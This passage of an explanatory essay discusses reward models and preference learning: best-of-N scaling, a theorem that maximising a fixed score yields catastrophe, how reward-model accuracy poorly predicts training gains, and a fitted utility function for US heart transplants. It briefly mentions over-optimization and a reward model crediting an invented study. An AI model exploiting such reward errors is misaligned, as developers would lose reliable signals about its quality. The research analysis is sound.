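Real answers are not independent, since comparing two polite answers also gives information about a third. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the formula using a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of the large model's comparisons and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-N selection reached with each. The results closely followed the square root of log *M* (R² between 0.95 and 0.99). For the smallest reward model, log *M* fitted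 about as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth was slow under both.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an extremely capable agent that maximises a fixed score for outcomes, such as a utility function fitted to choice data. They prove that, under certain conditions, the result is catastrophic unless the score contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. A choice between two options supplies at most one bit, so 10,000 comparisons supply at most 10,000 bits. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because doing great harm takes skill. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces good outcomes, much as stopping at six answers does in the table above.

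The argument depends on the premise that maximising an arbitrary score would usually ruin almost everything people care about. This premise is plausible for an agent that can rearrange the world, but much less so for software that can only choose which of two patients gets a kidney.

### Accuracy and training

Developers more often use a reward model to train a chatbot than to select among its answers. Training raises the probability of answers that score above the chatbot's average, so it depends on the gaps between scores. Accuracy depends only on their order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that this can make an accurate reward model a poor one to train with. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

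$$\big(\text{variance of the scores of the chatbot's answers}\big)^{-1/3} .$$

Suppose a chatbot gives three answers equally often. One reward model scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, and another scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Both rank the answers correctly, but the variance of the second model's scores is 2,500 times smaller, which makes the theorem's minimum training time about 14 times longer. Rescaling the scores would fix this case, but it would not help if the second model also had large gaps between answers that the chatbot almost never gives, because those gaps would already take up most of the scale.

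A second theorem, for a simplified chatbot with one adjustable number per answer, shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks nearly every pair of answers wrongly. The inaccurate model only has to score one good answer far above the rest. Training then moves quickly towards that answer, so the model's other mistakes hardly matter.

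Razin and colleagues tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, again using an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the language model's own answers and answers from a public dataset. They built a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true rewards without changing their order. The table shows three of the six.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the chatbot's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
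|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the chatbot's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one of the imperfect models even worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the chatbot's answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94.

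These correlations come from a few reward models, one of which the researchers had designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative figure is not a general rule. The result also concerns speed, and in longer training with an imperfect model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. For best-of-N selection, a perfectly accurate model is always the best choice because only the order of the scores matters.

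The second row of the table shows the risk of relying on benchmarks. A developer who tested the imperfect models only on the dataset's answers would have chosen the one that was least accurate on the chatbot's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that training chatbots with models like this one worked poorly and tended to end in over-optimization.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) confirm that accuracy on held-out comparisons is a weak guide to the results of training. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward was below 0.4 for every language model and negative in some settings.

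One reason is that some errors help. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. If the chatbot gives the mediocre answer far more often than the best one, training makes the mediocre answer even more likely and then stalls. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, training leads directly to the best one. Shang and colleagues devised a measure of accuracy that ignores errors unlikely to do harm. It usually predicted the gain better, but its correlation with the gain also stayed below 0.4.

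Other tests have predicted results better by changing what they measure. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before judging. Their accuracy in picking the right answer only weakly predicted the performance of the chatbots trained with them. A score that also checked their reasons had a correlation of 0.95 with that performance on one dataset. The reasons matter because reward models that agree on a fixed set of pairs may disagree on the new answers that training produces. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the mismatch between benchmark accuracy and results the "proxy gap", and reports that its own benchmark tracks the results of both best-of-N selection and training more closely than other benchmarks do.

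### A utility function for heart transplants

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) fitted a utility function in order to optimize it. They argue that asking people which of two patients should get an organ confuses means with ends. They instead asked people to compare outcomes for the whole US heart-transplant system, each described by six numbers, such as years of life gained per heart and the share of waiting patients who survive a year.

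The researchers assumed that utility is a weighted sum of the six outcomes, because the number of questions needed to optimize an arbitrary utility function can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Their software chose each question based on earlier answers, to narrow down the possible weights as quickly as possible. The 26 people who finished answered about 40 questions each. The researchers excluded another 22 people, who gave up after eight questions on average.

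Each participant then judged ten more randomly chosen pairs. The fitted weights predicted 75.8 per cent of these answers, or 80 per cent when answers of "too close to call" were excluded. For the 13 participants who had explained some of their choices, the researchers also gave language models the explanations and earlier answers. The best language-model method predicted 79.2 per cent of this group's answers, and the weighted sum predicted 82.3 per cent. The difference of four answers out of 130 is too small to show that the weighted sum is better, but the explanations gave the language models no visible advantage over the six fitted weights.

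The researchers averaged the weights across participants to turn them into a policy. Using records from January to March 2019, they calculated which allocation of hearts would have maximised the average utility if all later donors and patients had already been known. They trained a neural network to imitate those decisions without that knowledge, then simulated April to December.

| Average result | Current rules | Most life gained first | Fitted utility |
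|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 |

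The new policy reached 95 per cent of the utility possible with perfect foresight, and the current rules reached 66 per cent. Zilberstein and colleagues conclude that their policy is much better aligned with human values. But both percentages are based on the utility they had fitted and optimized. The higher score shows that the optimization worked. Showing that people prefer the new policy would require asking them to compare the two policies' results.

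The survey also contributed less to the improvement than the headline figures suggest. The policy in the middle column, which needs no survey, gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life and achieves 92 per cent of the increase in utility. The fitted weights mainly added transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities.

The simulation may overestimate the years of life gained under both new policies. Nobody knows how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else, so the simulation relies on statistical predictions. The policies use predictions of the same kind to choose patients, so they are more likely to choose a patient whose gain is overestimated. The simulation then counts the overestimate as a benefit, as the reward model did with the invented study.

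### Why a simple utility function may still be the better choice

People can read a weighted sum of six outcomes and object to it, an advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. The average weights were 0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, 0.12 for transplants within a year, 0.10 for hard-to-match patients, 0.09 for disadvantaged communities and 0.04 for distance. A patients' group could argue that 0.09 is too low, and planners could rerun the optimization with 0.20 to see how many years of life would be lost. Anyone can also see that the list omits quality of life after the operation. A reward model's failure to detect invented studies is much harder to find among millions of parameters.

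People could also question whose weights these are. The researchers recruited through academic communities, and 14 of the 26 participants had doctorates. Participants also disagreed about how much weight to give hard-to-match patients. The average was 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few people must have given them far more weight than the average.

This openness has limits. The weights apply to outcomes rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a weight of 0.37 means little to a reader who doesn't know the original range. A neural network allocates the hearts, so a patient could read the system's goals but not easily find out why someone else got a particular heart. The current rules instead sort patients into 68 priority tiers, which makes each decision easy to explain but doesn't show how much distance should count against survival.

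### Checks for predicting and for deciding

If a model only has to predict choices between the same kind of options, accuracy and log-likelihood on held-out data are suitable checks. So is calibration, meaning that an answer the model gives a 70 per cent chance of being chosen is chosen about 70 per cent of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated reward models also tended to be accurate, though some models did well on only one measure.

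If a model will make decisions, people need to judge the options it would select. In the example with 40 answers, a test on 200 random pairs would include the bad answer only about ten times, so the model would still score 95 per cent. If the test instead used ten pairs that each included the model's top answer, the model would get all ten wrong. The judges need full information, including anything the model leaves out, or they may miss the invented study too. Developers should repeat the test as they strengthen the optimization, as the summarization researchers did, and stop when people no longer prefer the results.

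It also helps to optimize several models that fit equally well and compare their top choices. A model with linear weights can make the same choices as a strict order of priorities on one set of patients and different choices on another, so the cases where the models disagree are good ones to ask people about.

The most useful check of the heart-transplant policy would be to show participants the six results of the current rules beside the six results of the new policy, without labels, and ask which they prefer. If most people chose the current rules, the fitted utility would have failed as a guide to policy, even though it had predicted three-quarters of their earlier answers.
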